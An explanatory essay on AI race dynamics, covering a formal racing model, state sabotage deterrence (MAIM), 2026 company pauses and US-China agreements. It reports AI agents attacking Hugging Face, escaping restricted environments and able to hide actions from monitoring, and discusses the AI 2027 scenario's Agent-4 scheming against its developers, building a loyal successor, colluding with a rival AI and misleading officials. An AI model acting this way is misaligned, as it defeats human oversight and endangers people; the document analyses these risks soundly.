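Rivalry can interfere with an AI before it acts. Developers who rush may give it the wrong aims, or a hostile state may wreck it during development. Rivalry can also help an AI, because a government afraid of falling behind may give it chips, money and authority that the government would otherwise withhold.

### How a race makes developers less careful

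*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random skill level between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The probability that its AI works as intended equals the team's safety level; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

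A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind which team succeeds. If e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose µ is 1, two teams have an enmity of 1, and neither knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. A win is worth 0.8, so the team gains 0.008. It also loses 0.005, because its AI is 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster in the half of cases where it wins. Each team therefore gains from cutting safety until both reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The chance of a disaster is then 50%, and both teams are worse off than if they had stayed at 0.8.

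With five teams, each expects to win only one time in five, so the same small cut costs it 0.002 instead of 0.005. The teams keep cutting until their safety level is 0.2, and the chance of a disaster is 80%. In general, n teams that know nothing about anyone's skill choose a safety level of

µ/(en)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the chance of a disaster when µ is 1, worked out from the model's formulas.

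| Teams | What they know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Nobody's skill | 50% | 0% |
| Two | Only their own skill | 67% | 56% |
| Two | Everyone's skill | 67% | 42% |
| Five | Nobody's skill | 80% | 60% |
| Five | Only their own skill | 83% | 72% |
| Five | Everyone's skill | 83% | 67% |

Lower enmity always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but can make it safer when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. If µ is 6 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of a disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only unskilled teams take risks in that case, and an unskilled team is unlikely to beat four others.

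Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's skill. If they all know each other's skill, the leader takes fewer precautions the smaller its lead, and hardly any when the lead is tiny. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which is just low enough to make overtaking unattractive.

### How far the racing model applies

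The percentages aren't forecasts. Nobody has measured enmity between AI companies on the model's scale. In the model, every team feels the same enmity towards every other. Teams choose their safety level only once, so they can't learn from a small accident before a big one. They also can't make agreements, and customers and regulators can't punish them for carelessness. In practice, some safety work makes a product better for customers, for example by preventing an AI from deleting their files.

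*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the possibility that people discover a team's carelessness and refuse to use its product. For example, suppose two careful teams would split a market equally, but a team that skips precautions works 50% faster and so takes 60% of it. If precautions have no drawback except the time they take, and a team caught skipping them gets nothing, then a team gains on average by skipping them only if the chance of discovery is below one in six. These figures are invented, but they show that moderately good detection can remove the incentive to skip precautions.

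People behave somewhat as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Their choices also depended on their opponent's last move, not just on their own tolerance for risk. A laboratory game can't show what an executive with a board and a legal department would do, but the pattern suggests that companies that are behind would be the hardest to persuade to slow down.

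*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In their model, the firms race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, because a company that can't see its rival's progress can't tell whether the rival is still holding back. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance makes a single race safer, whereas this result concerns restraint that has to last.

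Racing is also likely to lead to secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that secrecy makes public debate about the risks harder, and that developers willing to abandon safety may finish first. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the programmes were probably too small to compete with today's largest companies.

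If a race to build AI produces a system with the wrong aim, such as maximising reported cures rather than actual cures, greater capability makes matters worse. The system would be better at achieving that aim, and its designers would have lost the outcome they intended before any patient was treated.

### The claim that states would sabotage a rival's AI

A state that fears losing the race could try to stop the leader instead of catching up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that major powers would try to stop any rival that made a bid for superintelligence, because a rival that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone, and one that kept control could dominate everyone else. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. The reasoning is similar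 to Fearon's account of a declining state that attacks because it can't trust a rising one to restrain itself later.

They describe a series of increasingly serious attacks. Spies first learn what the project is doing. Hackers or insiders then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often, so that the finished AI performs poorly. If that doesn't work, the attacker can openly disrupt a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then bomb the data centre itself. A state could also threaten targets unrelated to AI.

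Hendrycks and colleagues think a state couldn't protect its project well enough to ignore these threats. Data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They conclude that a project is likely to fail if any capable rival considers it an unacceptable risk.

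This only works as a deterrent if rivals detect the project in time. Large data centres are visible from space, and Hendrycks and colleagues say a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But satellite images don't show what the chips are computing. Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals may not know which signs to look for, since a better algorithm can produce a sudden advance without a larger data centre. If US models are only a few months ahead of Chinese ones, a three-month delay in detecting an advance may be too long.

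Sabotage can also be hard to attribute. Secret sabotage is useful because training runs are unpredictable and the victim may blame bad luck. But a victim who blames bad luck will try again, so the sabotage can delay a project without deterring it. A government might also mistake an accident, such as a cooling system failing during a crisis, for an attack by its rival and retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states explain in advance how they would respond to each kind of threat, which would reduce such mistakes but also make covert attacks harder to deny.

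Covert sabotage may also fail to stop an AI project. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium. An AI developer could likewise recover from an attack if it kept copies of its model in several places. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, raises the more serious problem that covert sabotage may stop working. An advanced AI might itself cause this by finding and repairing the flaws that hackers use. States would then have to rely on threats to fire missiles, and the resulting standoff would be unstable.

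Finally, the threat has to be credible. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation for a nuclear attack, which would be obvious, whereas MAIM threatens to attack a country that has only trained an AI and may have nuclear weapons of its own. David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposed trigger, an AI that rapidly improves itself, is too vague and would come too late. A developer could approach it in small steps, each of which seemed too minor to justify a war.

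These objections make it doubtful that sabotage would reliably prevent superintelligence. But even without a perfect system of deterrence, one frightened government could damage a data centre and delay a project by years. It might do so even if the AI's aims were good, because an AI that can design a cure can probably design a pathogen, and a rival would have trouble telling a medical project from a weapons project. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could check a site and report only whether it was building something dangerous, without revealing its secrets. Both governments would have to trust the inspector, which is the same problem the disarmament AI faces.

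Sabotage works best while an AI is in training, when it depends on one project's chips and can't defend itself. Once thousands of organisations run copies of it in several countries, a rival that destroyed a data centre might achieve very little.

### What AI companies gave up in 2026

Companies had many reasons to say in 2026 that they wanted a slower race, so actions that put them at a disadvantage are better evidence of restraint than their statements. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this promise in February. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what the racing model predicts, since the leader in that model is careful only when well ahead.

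In September, Amodei called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and international cooperation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. They gave up nothing by praising the essay. An employ letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, did not cost any company money either, although employees who criticise their industry in public may risk their own prospects. Letting in evaluators would be a real concession if they could publish their findings.

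Karpf agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its head asked for a slowdown. A company in the lead can benefit from a rule that slows everyone down. The companies also asked for an exemption from competition law so they could discuss their pace with each other. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call this request a ruse. Competitors allowed to agree on product delays might also find it easier to agree on prices. These suspicions give rivals and regulators a reason to reject a slowdown, though they don't show that it would be bad. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, adds that other forces were still pushing for speed.

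OpenAI did pause training, but only after its own systems had caused trouble. In July, its AI agents attacked the software company Hugging Face during a test. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. After a research model then used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use of these models resumed on 1 October.

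OpenAI must have lost research time during its eleven days without its best models. During the pause, it had AI agents try to escape their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) says that since July the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Another escape could have been very expensive, so the company was also protecting itself. The pause is good evidence that a company will stop briefly when continuing might harm it, but weaker evidence that it would stop for years to protect everyone else.

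In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No accident prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his estimate that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

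*Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post on techtrenches.dev, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or see when training begins. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, and it kept releasing products in the meantime. The post accepts that the delay probably happened, because a false statement to investors could have legal consequences. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the news, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

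Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides what qualifies. It wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Such a law would remove much of the disadvantage of waiting alone, at least against American competitors.

Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that setting a good example will be enough. Anthropic hopes its responsible practices will attract staff and customers, leading other companies to copy those practices. Zvi replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which leads others to do the same. If both are true, Anthropic makes each developer somewhat more careful but leaves them all less time before superintelligence, and nobody can yet measure which effect is larger.

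### What governments agreed

On 29 September, Donald Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies later agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline had passed when the signers met US officials on 3 December, so the accord was still mostly a set of promises.

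How effective the accord is will depend on the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole in its provision for independent assessments and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she has an interest in the answer, but her concern is reasonable because an auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient. The government could also give the accord legal force, and was considering doing so according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

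The United States and China agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

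Neither country gave up a chip or a training run in these agreements. A promise to involve humans in military decisions is also hard to verify, because an inspector can't easily tell whether an officer considered a recommendation or just pressed a button. The incident channel requires little of either country but could still be useful. If a Chinese power station failed because of an escaped American AI, a quick and honest warning might prevent Beijing from treating the failure as an attack.

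But three days before the summit, the US announced that exporters would need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. The rule was meant to stop Chinese firms from using the chips through foreign data centres. American firms stood to lose sales, so the rule showed that the US would accept lost sales to stay ahead. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China threatened countermeasures. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

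People who want a slower race disagree about how much one country can do alone. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. He would pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal with China, resuming only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a country which races makes its opponents more likely to race. Lifland's plan depends on China seeing an American pause as an invitation to negotiate, but China could also see it as a chance to catch up.

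### When fear of a rival keeps a suspect AI running

So far, rivalry has mostly been an obstacle, but it could help an AI whose aims people would oppose. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, describes how this might happen. Researchers at a fictional American company find evidence that their best AI, Agent-4, is working against them. With a Chinese competitor about two months behind, a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

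The scenario has two endings. In the race ending, the committee fears losing the lead and keeps Agent-4 running with some quick fixes. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. This successor becomes so useful that the government gives it a growing role in the economy and the armed forces, and the successor eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and returns to an older model that people can monitor more easily.

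This is fiction, so it can't show how likely either ending is, but the committee's choice can be rational by its own standards. Suppose that stopping would let a rival with a safe AI win. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, stopping is then worth 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. If the suspect AI has a probability r of causing a disaster, continuing is worth 1 − r, so the committee continues whenever r is less than e. With an enmity of 0.5, it would accept any risk of disaster below 50%. If it also thought the rival's AI had a 20% chance of causing a disaster, stopping would be worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and it would accept any risk below 60%.

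Hendrycks and colleagues contrast such gambles with the first atomic bomb test, which some scientists had feared might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. The calculation changes if the rival will stop too, because stopping is then worth almost as much as a safe success that arrives later. In that case, even a 10% risk of disaster may look foolish.

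OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in 2026 while competitors were close, which is some evidence against the race ending in AI 2027. However, OpenAI needed to stop for only 11 days, and Anthropic chose its own dates. Agent-4's owners would have had to give up their best system for much longer, based on alarming but disputable evidence, while the government was worried about China.

A hostile AI could also encourage the fear that protected it by exaggerating a rival's progress in its reports. Officials with no other source might believe it. A weaker state might knowingly accept the AI's help against a stronger one, as Tlaxcala accepted help from Cortés against the Aztecs.

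### How rivals might expose or block such an AI

Competitors also have reasons to find fault with each other's systems. A company that could prove its rival's model was dangerous might win the rival's customers, and a foreign government might leak the evidence to embarrass an opponent. Outsiders sometimes notice a problem before the developer does. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

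Independent evaluators can examine a developer's internal systems, which competitors can't. The Straits Times reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't checked the repairs. A similar outside report on Agent-4 would have made it harder for the committee to keep the evidence to itself.

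A warning from a competitor is less convincing, because the competitor would gain by giving it even if it were false. It would be more convincing if it came with evidence that others could check, such as a recording of the model sabotaging an experiment, or if giving it harmed the competitor. If a Chinese company found a dangerous flaw in its own model, stopped using it, and told the Americans that their model probably had the same flaw, the Americans would have more reason to listen.

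A rival could also block the AI by force. Sabotage that might destroy a useful medical project would also work on Agent-4 if the rival acted before the system had spread. Some rivals would prefer to steal the system. A government that obtained a copy and believed it could control the AI would have little reason to warn anyone, and the dangerous system would then be running in two countries.

Rival AIs might not keep each other in check. In the race ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems secretly make a deal while each government believes its AI is working for it. Two AIs with different aims might still compete, and one might expose the other to gain its owner's trust. But if both aimed to escape human control, each could gain more by cooperating than by reporting the other. Human rivalry would make their deal easier to hide, because the two governments would be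 reluctant to compare what they knew.
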